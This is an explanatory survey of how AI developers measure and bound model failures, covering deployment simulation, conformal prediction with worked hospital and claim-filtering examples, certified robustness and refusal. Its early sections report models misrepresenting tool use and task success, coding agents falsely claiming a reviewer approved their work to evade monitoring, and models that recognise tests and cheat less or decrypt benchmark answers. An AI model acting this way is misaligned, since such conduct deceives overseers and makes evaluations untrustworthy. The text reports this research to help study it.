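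Which remedy works also depends on why people leave. In the simulations from *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), a rule called equal opportunity was better at keeping groups represented when wrongful rejections drove users away. None of the four rules tested could keep groups represented when users left because of their own losses.

### Testing on conversations from real use

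The most direct way to get the right prompts is to take them from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next answer. An automatic grader checks the answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about tool use. After the release, they apply the same grader to real traffic to see how well the earlier results predicted the model's behavior.

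OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. The simulation's forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. Of 13 comparable cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12, while OpenAI's usual test of deliberately difficult prompts did so in only seven.

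A much simpler forecast, that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, was harder to beat. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would be more accurate than this forecast for GPT-5.4. Simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but not on average. It did better where rates had changed substantially. Those cases matter most for a release decision, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change that much.

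The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. The bigger errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the live product, such as the way tools worked, rather than from a change in prompts. When Williams and colleagues held the model and the simulation fixed and changed only the source of the conversations, the largest error was a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that ordinary changes in ChatGPT's traffic between releases have a moderate effect on these rates, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if a model could do something new and people began using it in new ways.

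Privacy rules limit which conversations OpenAI can use. The sample included only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI automatically removed identifying information. The sample excluded Temporary Chats, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic from other companies' products and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. People may well prefer a temporary chat for a sensitive medical or personal question. If so, the sample would underrepresent some of the prompts where a bad answer matters most.

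Real traffic also contains few rare events, so OpenAI does not expect deployment simulation to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It continues to use adversarial tests for rare, severe failures. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* still listed deployment simulation alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

Outside researchers can't see private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data, which is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. But WildChat contains mostly short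 chats, and Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehavior most closely tied to agents.

Agents need their own data. Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset, in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in about 2%, for example by falsely claiming that a reviewer had approved their work.

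### Models that recognize tests

Another advantage of prompts from real use is that models rarely mistake them for tests. A model that behaves better or worse when it recognizes a test will give misleading results even if the test covers the right topics in the right proportions.

Recent models are good at telling test conversations from real ones. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models a mixture of both and asked which were which. They measured the chance that a model would rate a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

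The gap can be much wider for the tests a developer actually uses. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations. In each group of conventional tests, it labeled at least 98.9% of the conversations as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It gave that label to only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real and 0.1% of those it classifies as tests. If it recognized 99% of tests and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests, its misbehavior rate would be about 0.11% in tests but 0.95% in use. Adding more test prompts wouldn't correct this error, only narrow the confidence interval around 0.11%. Reweighting the prompts wouldn't correct it either, because the model behaves differently on the same type of prompt in tests and in use.

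It is less clear how much recognition changes behavior in practice. A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about the question while working. Statements that it was in an alignment test appeared in GPT-5.2's reasoning in 27% of conversations from a set of scheming tests and in none from the capability tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that such statements have little effect on what models do. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on its behavior had so far been modest.

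Newer models may respond more strongly to signs that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed (57% to 53%). This was one artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Recognizing a test can distort scores for ability as well as behavior. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

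*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), the best direct comparison, examined how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models did worse in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they know someone is watching. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and a false description moved them in the opposite direction from a true one. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. A model might, for instance, ignore a restriction because it thinks the test is about finishing the task.

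Test results can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, and an evaluator who doesn't know which can't correct them. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how these choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

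## Statistical guarantees for a group or a single prompt

If the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and the model behaves the same way on both, a developer can use conformal prediction to guarantee an error rate for the model's predictions without knowing how the model works. This rate is normally an average over all prompts. Statisticians have proved that no useful method can guarantee it for each prompt without further assumptions, but guarantees for a fixed list of groups are possible.

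### Split conformal prediction with nine patients

Suppose a model reads a patient's notes and predicts how many days the patient will stay in hospital. Nine patients who played no part in training the model have now gone home, so the hospital knows how far off each prediction was:

0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.5 and 4.0 days

These nine patients are the calibration set. The hospital wants intervals that contain the true length of stay 80% of the time. Split conformal prediction, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) describe it in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, works like this:

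1. Choose the error rate a, here 0.2.
2. Sort the n calibration errors and take the one with rank (n + 1) × (1 − a), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest error is 2.5 days.
3. For each new patient, return the prediction plus or minus that error. If the model predicts six days, the interval runs from 3.5 to 8.5.

If the new patient comes from the same distribution as the other nine, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten errors. The interval contains the true length of stay whenever the new error is one of the eight smallest, which happens 80% of the time. This argument holds for any model, but a bad model has large calibration errors and therefore wide intervals.

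A 95% interval would require the tenth smallest error, but there are only nine, so the interval would have to be infinitely wide. The hospital would need at least 19 patients for a finite interval.

The same method works for multiple-choice questions. The error can be 1 minus the probability the model gives the correct option, and the method returns every option whose error would be within the threshold if it were correct. In both cases, coverage is the chance that the interval or set contains the truth.

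The 80% is also an average over the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. With only nine patients, there is about a 7% chance of drawing a set so unrepresentative that the intervals cover fewer than 60% of new patients. This risk is much smaller with larger sets. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) proves a bound showing that 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 90% give at least a 95% chance that the true coverage is 87% or more.

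### One group can have far lower coverage

This guarantee is called marginal coverage, because it averages over all the cases that might arrive. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25.

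Pooling the calibration errors can easily produce a less extreme version. Suppose 90% of the hospital's patients have routine conditions, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 2 days. The other 10% have complex conditions, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 10 days. The target is 90%, and the calibration set is very large.

| Calibration | Interval, routine | Interval, complex | Coverage, routine | Coverage, complex | Coverage, all |
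|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | ± 1.96 days | ± 1.96 days | 97.8% | 19.6% | 90% |
| Separate | ± 1.8 days | ± 9 days | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With pooled calibration, four in five complex patients get an interval that misses the true value. More calibration data would not help them, because the pooled threshold already has exactly its target coverage across all patients.

### Why no method can promise this for every prompt

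A patient would prefer conditional coverage, meaning that the interval contains the true value with probability 1 − a among patients with exactly their features. Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 showed that no method can usefully guarantee this without assumptions about the data. As Barber and colleagues restate the result, a method that guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution produces intervals with infinite average length at almost every point whose individual probability is zero.

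This is because the calibration set almost never contains the same case twice. However well the model did on similar prompts, the data can't rule out that this prompt is an exception. One method does achieve conditional coverage, by returning every possible value with probability 1 − a and no values otherwise. Its output includes the correct value at the promised rate but gives no information about what that value is.

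Barber and colleagues then ask for a weaker guarantee, coverage of 1 − a within every group that makes up at least a share d of cases. A crude way to get this is to require marginal coverage of 1 − ad. By the earlier limit on a group's failure rate, the miss rate in any such group is then at most ad/d = a.

For 90% coverage in every 2% group, a is 0.1 and d is 0.02, so the marginal coverage must be 99.8%. The calibration set needs at least 499 cases. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the intervals are almost 1.9 times as wide as ordinary 90% intervals, and with heavier tails they can be many times wider.

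Barber and colleagues' main theorem is that no method can do much better:

average length ≥ the minimum, over c from 0 to 1, of (1 − a)/(1 − ca) × L(1 − cad)

Here L(r) is the shortest average length that someone who knew the distribution exactly could achieve with marginal coverage r. The number c accounts for methods that sometimes return an empty interval and compensate with wider ones the rest of the time. Doing this shortens the average length only a little, because the fraction is never below 1 − a and L(1 − cad) is never below L(1 − ad). In the example, the average length is therefore at least 0.9 × L(0.998).

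### The proof and its premises

The proof turns a guarantee for every group of prompts into a guarantee for every set of outcomes:

1. Pick any set B of prompt–outcome pairs with a total probability of at least d. For instance, B could contain the 2% of cases with the most extreme outcomes.
2. Draw a huge pool of cases from the real distribution, some in B and some outside it. No prompt occurs twice, so each prompt in the pool has only one outcome. The prompts whose pairs are in B therefore form an ordinary group of prompts.
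3. Treat the pool as a distribution in its own right. The guarantee holds for every distribution, so the method must cover this group at rate 1 − a.
4. If the pool is large enough, a calibration set drawn from it is practically indistinguishable from one drawn from the real distribution. The method must therefore cover B at rate 1 − a under the real distribution too.

The intervals thus have to contain 90% of even the most extreme 2% of outcomes, so they must reach about as far into the tails as 99.8% intervals do.

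Each premise suggests a way to avoid the conclusion. Step 3 relies on a strange distribution in which neighboring prompts can have unrelated outcomes. If similar prompts have similar outcomes, some methods approach conditional coverage as the data grow. This assumption is reasonable for blood pressure but riskier for language, where changing "adult" to "infant" in a question about a dose changes the correct answer.

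Step 2 assumes that prompts don't repeat. A help desk that receives the same question thousands of times can calibrate that question separately. The theorem doesn't apply directly to language models, because every text prompt has a nonzero probability. But most long prompts will appear at most once in any calibration set, so the developer has much the same problem.

The most practical option is to seek coverage only for a list of groups that matter, rather than for every group. More complex lists require more data. Suppose the developer represents each prompt by 4,096 numbers and wants coverage in every sufficiently large group that a flat boundary can separate from the rest. Barber and colleagues show, for a slightly stronger definition of coverage, that the same lower bound on interval length then applies to any method with fewer than about 2,000 data points. Useful intervals are possible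 with simpler lists or much more data.

### Calibrating listed groups

If the groups don't overlap, the developer can run split conformal prediction separately in each one, as in the second row of the hospital table. Each group then gets its own guarantee but needs its own calibration data. A random calibration set of 1,000 prompts contains only about 20 from a group that makes up 2% of prompts. Twenty is enough for a finite 90% interval, but the group's actual coverage could be well above or below 90%.

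Overlapping groups are harder to handle because a prompt can belong to more than one, as a Hindi medical prompt belongs to both the Hindi and medical groups. Barber and colleagues propose calculating a threshold for each group and using the largest one that applies to the prompt. This is safe but can make the intervals wider than they need to be.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès fit the thresholds jointly instead. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) explain the method in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*. With these two groups, the threshold could be

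threshold = b₀ + b₁ (if the prompt is in Hindi) + b₂ (if it is medical)

The method chooses the three numbers by quantile regression. For a target of 90%, each calibration error above its threshold adds a penalty of 0.9 times its distance from the threshold, and each error below adds 0.1 times that distance. A small increase in b₁ lowers the penalty by 0.9 per unit for each Hindi prompt whose error is above its threshold and raises it by 0.1 per unit for each one below. At the best value of b₁, these effects balance, so 10% of the Hindi prompts have errors above their thresholds. The same argument applies to medical prompts and to the whole set.

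The new prompt's error is unknown, so the method refits the regression with each possible value in turn and keeps the values that fall within the fitted threshold. A randomized version gives exactly 90% coverage in every listed group.

Hindi medical prompts could still have low coverage, as in the earlier example, where they could fail a third of the time without affecting the results for Hindi or for medicine. The developer can add a fourth term for the combination, but each extra term needs more data. Duchi analyses a simpler version that fits the regression only once. Its error for a group is roughly proportional to 1/√w, where w is the group's share of prompts, so the error for a 2% group is about seven times the error for the whole set. He shows that no method can do much better in general.

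### Learning the groups from the data

Sometimes the developer doesn't know which groups matter, or can't ask users about sensitive attributes. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, SGCP, that tries to learn the relevant differences. SGCP fits several typical error distributions and represents each case as a weighted mixture of them. It then converts each error into a percentile of that case's mixture and applies ordinary conformal prediction to the percentiles. An error of three days might be at the 95th percentile for a routine patient but only the 30th for a complex one.

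Zhong and colleagues tested SGCP on four datasets, including hospital records from MIMIC-IV, with a target coverage of 90%. The coverage gap is the average distance between a group's coverage and 90%, and the set size is the average number of possible outcomes in a prediction set.

| Method, on MIMIC-IV | Overall coverage | Coverage gap (points) | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled calibration | 90.8% | 27.1 | 1.23 |
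| Protecting one attribute at a time | 94.5% | 8.0 | 1.26 |
| Protecting all attributes jointly | 96.5% | 19.7 | 2.80 |
| FaReG, which learns explicit groups | 90.2% | 0.5 | 1.17 |
| SGCP | 90.1% | 0.8 | 1.11 |

SGCP almost eliminated the gap while returning the smallest sets. The result for joint protection is odd. Coverage above the 90% target can add at most 10 points to the gap, so some groups must have been far below the target, which calibration within each group is supposed to prevent on average. This makes the comparison with joint protection less convincing than the one with pooled calibration.

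On Nursery, a dataset of school admissions, SGCP's gap was still 11.8 points, compared with 20.4 for pooled calibration. The theory allows such a gap because SGCP guarantees only marginal coverage. Its bound for a group is 90% minus the difference between the group's percentiles and everyone else's, which a developer can't measure without identifying the group.

### Removing claims until the rest are correct

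An interval makes sense for a length of stay, but not for a paragraph of medical advice. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapt conformal prediction to text by deleting the claims most likely to be wrong:

1. Split each answer in the calibration set into separate claims and have people mark each claim true or false.
2. Give every claim a confidence score. One option is to sample five more answers to the same prompt and count how many contain the claim.
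3. For each calibration answer, record the score of its highest-scoring false claim, or zero if every claim is true. Deleting everything up to that score would leave only true claims.
4. Sort these n numbers and take the one with rank (n + 1) × (1 − a), rounded up, as the threshold.
5. In a new answer, keep only the claims that score above the threshold.

Suppose nine calibration answers give the values 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. For a target of 80%, the threshold is the eighth value, 0.6. If the claims in a new answer score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the method removes the last claim because its score is below the threshold. By the same ranking argument as before, there is at least an 80% chance that all the claims left in a new answer are true.

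Mohri and Hashimoto applied this to GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. On biographies, filtering raised the share of answers free of false claims from about 25% to about 80% and removed around half of the claims. On search questions, it raised that share by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it achieved a similar gain by removing about a tenth of the claims. Because each calibration set had only 25 answers, the share of correct answers varied by about 9 percentage points from one random split to another.

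The method assumes that an answer is correct if each of its claims is. This causes a problem in reasoning, where deleting one step can leave the next without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses the problem by keeping only claims that are both factual and coherent together. Even so, if the filter deletes a correct warning about alcohol from advice on a drug, the advice can become dangerous even though every remaining sentence may be true.

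### Different subjects need different thresholds

Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee is marginal, so some topics can have many more errors than others. Cherian and colleagues found this in biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote about people on Wikipedia, whom they grouped by how often readers viewed their pages. A single threshold gave less reliable results for obscure people, about whom the model had probably seen less text. Gibbs and colleagues' method brought every group close to the target by deleting more from biographies of obscure people and less from biographies of famous people. The experiment used a lenient standard of reliability, which allowed up to three false claims per biography.

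On medical questions, Cherian and colleagues allowed no false claims. With the frequency score and a target of 90%, the filter kept an average of 24% of the claims. They then trained a weighted combination of four scores to keep as many claims as possible, which raised the average to 39%.

Another version of the method lets the guarantee vary and aims to keep at least 70% of each answer. It reports the probability that everything it keeps is correct, and it can calibrate these probabilities within each listed group as well as overall. In the medical experiment, the reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%. For the question "How often is a shingles vaccine required?", a 90% guarantee meant deleting nearly the whole answer, but a 63% guarantee preserved almost all of it. Reporting the lower probability is honest, but a patient may not know what to do with an answer that has a 37% chance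 of containing an error.

Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, object that high-stakes uses need a fixed error rate. Their method, MACI, calibrates separately in non-overlapping groups, such as types of medical question, and guarantees the same rate in each. Its filter sorts the claims in an answer by their estimated probability of being true and keeps claims until the product of their probabilities would fall below the threshold, rather than judging each claim alone. This accounts for the length of the answer, since twenty claims that are each 97% likely to be true have only a 54% chance of all being true if their errors are independent. Noh and colleagues report that MACI, which combines estimates from several language models, kept substantially more claims than earlier conformal methods at the required error rate.

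### Empty answers count as correct

If the filter deletes every claim, the empty answer contains no false ones, so it counts as a success. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) writes the success rate as

share of empty answers + share of non-empty answers × share of those that are fully supported

A system that answers only 10% of questions and makes an error in half of those answers has a success rate of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%.

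Something close to this happened in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), which filtered answers from systems that search for documents in up to three rounds before writing. The experiments used two older models and 60 questions from each of three datasets, with a target of 95%.

| Model | Dataset | Claims kept | Answers not empty | Non-empty answers fully supported |
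|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 8.4% | 22.0% | 90.8% |
| | Natural Questions | 14.9% | 31.9% | 92.6% |
| | TriviaQA | 28.2% | 51.4% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | HotpotQA | 5.2% | 10.8% | 78.5% |
| | Natural Questions | 4.4% | 9.7% | 71.7% |
| | TriviaQA | 31.1% | 48.4% | 95.1% |

All six systems met the 95% target when empty answers counted as successes. But GPT-4o-mini answered fewer than one in ten of the Natural Questions, and many of those answers contained an unsupported claim. The 71.7% is an average over 100 random splits of the data, and pooling the splits gives a worse result. In the pooled data, 9.7% of responses had any content and 3.57% had an unsupported claim, so about 37% of the non-empty answers contained an unsupported claim.

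A stricter target didn't make GPT-4o-mini's remaining answers on this dataset more reliable. When Rehman and Yeh raised the target from 85% to 95%, the fully supported share of its non-empty answers fell slightly, from 74.3% to 71.7%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 83.6% to 92.6%. Their score measures how similar a claim is to the retrieved documents, and a false claim can be very similar to a relevant document.

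The small calibration sets probably made the loss of text worse. With 30 calibration answers and a target of 95%, the rank in the formula is 31 × 0.95, which rounds up to 30. The threshold is therefore the highest that any of the 30 answers required, so a single high-scoring false claim can cause the filter to remove every claim from most new answers. A better score and more data would reduce the loss. At a target of 90%, the six systems kept between 20% and 60% of their claims. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* reports that between 17% and 60% of answers were not empty after filtering, depending on the model and dataset.

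*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting the share of answers that are non-empty, the accuracy of those answers, and whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question. The paper also found that small models trained to check whether a document supports a claim scored claims as well as large language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

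They also tested the filter on answers that contained more errors than the calibration set. When they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, the share of fully correct answers fell well below the target. When they put enough false claims into the calibration answers too, the filter met the target again but left many more answers empty.

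## Certifying or checking each answer

Some guarantees don't average over prompts, so unlike conformal filters, they don't depend on a representative set of test prompts. A developer can prove something about one input and everything close to it, about every possible prompt, or about the answer the model has just given. The impossibility of conditional coverage doesn't rule these guarantees out, because they establish only that an answer meets a specification (a precise statement of what counts as acceptable), not that it is true.

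### Randomized smoothing

An attacker can often fool an image classifier by changing the pixels so slightly that people don't notice. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a classifier that small changes provably can't fool. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label.

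With two possible labels, the proof works like this:

1. Suppose the ordinary classifier gives label A to a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half. The noise has standard deviation σ.
2. An attacker moves the image by a distance d, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The cloud of noisy copies moves by the same distance.
3. The proof assumes nothing about the ordinary classifier except p, so it has to cover the worst classifier consistent with p. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. The boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(p) away from the original image, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the p-quantile of the standard normal distribution.
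4. After the move, the center of the cloud is σ × Φ⁻¹(p) − d from the boundary. If this is positive, more than half of the copies still get label A.

The label therefore can't change within the certified radius

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16. For comparison, a distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel from black to white, or each of 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255.

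The developer has to estimate p by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence. If all 1,000 noisy copies get label A, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is about 1.2. With 100,000 copies, R could reach 1.9.

The certificate shows that the label stays the same for one image and its neighbors, but not that the label is correct. Cohen and colleagues therefore also measured how often labels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were both correct and certified.

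| Radius | Correct and certified at this radius | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. These percentages are averages over images. Earlier work cited in *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) found that using the same noise level for every input leads to unequal accuracy between classes.

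### What counts as a small change to a text

Gaussian noise doesn't work on words, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a shade of gray can. Huang and colleagues instead delete words at random and take a vote among the classifier's labels for the shortened texts. Their certificate covers changes up to a certain edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another.

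The simplest version deletes each word with the same probability q. If an attacker replaces r words, the deletion removes all of them with probability q^r, and the shortened text is then the same as it would have been without the attack. The share of votes for a label can therefore fall by at most 1 − q^r. Suppose a safety filter uses q = 0.9 and 95% of the shortened versions of a prompt get the label "harmless". After five replacements, that share is still at least

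0.95 − (1 − 0.9⁵) = 0.54

so the verdict can't change. With six replacements, the bound falls to 0.48 and the guarantee is lost.

Huang and colleagues delete a larger share of the words in longer texts, which can lose more words and still be understandable. In tests on four tasks, including spam detection, this increased the average certified radius by more than 50% over earlier methods and lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

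A small edit can completely change what a text means. Replacing one word turns "How do I kill weeds?" into "How do I kill people?" If a certificate covers both prompts, the filter is guaranteed to give them the same verdict, so it must get one of them wrong. A paraphrase of a harmful request, however, can change almost every word and fall outside the certified radius. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. *CluCERT* (2025) uses synonym substitutions, which are closer to what most people would call a harmless change, but dictionary synonyms aren't always interchangeable in context.

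### Staying on topic for every prompt

The certificates above apply to classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, certify generated text. Their method, VALID, is for chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as answering health questions. It adds a small guide model, which the developer trains only on text from the intended subject:

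1. The main model writes an answer y to prompt x. Let N be the number of tokens in the answer.
2. The system computes L(y | x), the probability that the main model writes exactly this answer to this prompt, and G(y), the probability of the same text under the guide model. The guide never receives the prompt.
3. If L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y), the system returns the answer. The developer chooses k.
4. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times in total, and then declines to answer.

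This gives a limit for any particular answer y:

probability of returning y ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

To see why, consider a single try. If y fails the test in step 3, the system can't return it. If y passes, the main model's probability of writing it was at most 2^(kN) × G(y). Allowing T tries multiplies this limit by at most T. The prompt doesn't appear in the limit, so the limit holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks not yet invented.

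Suppose k is 2, T is 1 and an answer has 20 tokens. If the answer explains tax fraud, the guide might give its tokens a typical probability of 0.01, so the limit is (4 × 0.01)²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸. If the answer is ordinary health advice with a typical probability of 0.3 per token, the limit is (4 × 0.3)²⁰, or about 38. Since no probability exceeds 1, the certificate doesn't restrict that answer.

The limit applies to one exact wording. A billion different explanations of tax fraud, each with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, would together have a probability of 10%. Emde and colleagues explain that adding up the limits for all off-topic texts is intractable, so they report ε, the highest limit in a sample of such texts. They suggest that a company with ten requests per second could use an ε of about 10⁻⁹ if it can tolerate one off-topic answer from the sample per year. That is about right for a single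 text, but if the sample contained 1,000 texts, the same ε would allow up to about 300 such answers a year.

In their medical experiment, the main model was Llama-3-8B and the guide was about 40 times smaller. With ε at 10⁻⁵ and a single try, VALID wrongly rejected 15% of medical answers. Emde and colleagues also used PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. They counted a question as correct only if the model chose the right option and VALID accepted the correct written answer. The score was 73.4% without a certificate, 66.7% with ε at 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with ε at 10⁻¹⁰.

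An answer can be on topic and still be wrong. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when asked how often to shower. The guide would accept this because it is a normal answer to a tax question. The researchers also warn that the guide may not be able to tell apart similar sentences with opposite meanings. A health chatbot with this certificate could still recommend a fatal dose, even though it would be very unlikely to reproduce a given set of tax-fraud instructions.

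### What "almost surely safe" means

A developer can also limit the harm within each answer. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) does this with InferenceGuard, a method that controls how a model writes without retraining it. A cost function scores the answer as the model writes it, and the system subtracts each score from a safety budget. If the budget runs out, the answer gets an infinite penalty.

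Exhausting the budget carries an infinite penalty, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so makes the expected penalty infinite. The core of the theorem is that if any way of answering a prompt has a finite expected penalty, the best one stays within the budget with probability one ("almost surely"). The argument requires costs that are never negative, since otherwise harmless sentences could restore the budget that a harmful one had used. RePO's rectified cost prevents the same kind of compensation between prompts.

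The theorem is about the best possible way of writing an answer, but the real system only searches for it, by generating several continuations at a time and keeping the most promising. Ji and colleagues found that, with a budget of 10, 91.04% of answers from Alpaca-7B stayed within the budget, so about one in 11 did not. For Beaver-7B-v3, which had already received safety training, the figure was 100%. The test set has 3,400 samples, so even a perfect result is compatible with a failure rate of about one in 1,100.

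"Safe" here means that the total cost is at most 10 according to the cost model that Dai and colleagues trained, the same one that penalized the locksmith answer. A different cost model would define "safe" differently and have its own errors. For example, the classifier that Pandit and colleagues trained as a replacement agrees with human safety judgments about 92% of the time. Ji and colleagues observe that the highest total cost stays just under the limit while the system maximizes the reward, so a higher limit may let through more harm. They leave open whether the guarantee extends to jailbreaks.

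### Checking the answer itself

For some tasks, a program can check the answer against an exact specification. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that each step of a mathematical proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. As Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, so nobody has to understand the proof or the model that wrote it. The model's error rate doesn't matter as long as the system discards every answer that fails the check.

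Such a check certifies one answer, so each new proof a model writes needs its own check. When the answer is a program, a proof of correctness can cover every input the program might receive, whereas tests cover only the inputs that someone tried.

Tests that pass few incorrect programs can still leave many errors among the programs they accept. Suppose a model writes a correct program 10% of the time, and the tests pass every correct program and 2% of incorrect ones. Of 1,000 programs, 100 correct ones and 18 incorrect ones pass, so 15% of the accepted programs are wrong. If the model were correct 90% of the time, only 0.2% of the accepted programs would be wrong. The reliability of an accepted answer therefore depends on the model as well as the tests, and is lower on the kinds of task where the model is weak.

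The specification can also be incomplete. If it requires a sorting program only to return an ordered list, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. In mathematics, a formal statement may differ from the question the user had in mind. If the statement's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows, and the checker will accept a worthless proof.

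| Answer | What a program can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a theorem | Every step is valid | Whether the formal statement matches the question |
| Sorting program | The output is correct for every input | Whether the user needed a sorted list |
| Drug dose | The dose is below the maximum for the patient's weight | Whether this is the right drug |
| Advice on leaving a partner | Length and format | Whether the advice is good |

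Dalrymple and colleagues' examples show the same contrast. For translating a program between languages, the specification is that both versions behave equivalently and that the new one has none of the listed types of security flaw. For a medical assistant, it is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, a goal that a program could not check. They also discuss a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person's life, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Requiring the model never to give advice that it believes is harmful would avoid the first problem, but developers would then need a reliable way to find out what the model believes.

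### Refusing doubtful prompts

If an answer can't be checked, the system can still decline to give it. Suppose the new version of the earlier assistant gets 10,000 prompts and declines to answer when its confidence is low.

| Group | Prompts | Refused | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Pass rate on answered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 9,000 | 360 (4%) | 8,460 | 180 | 97.9% |
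| Less common language | 800 | 400 (50%) | 360 | 40 | 90% |
| Medical emergency | 200 | 160 (80%) | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| All prompts | 10,000 | 920 (9.2%) | 8,856 | 224 | 97.5% |

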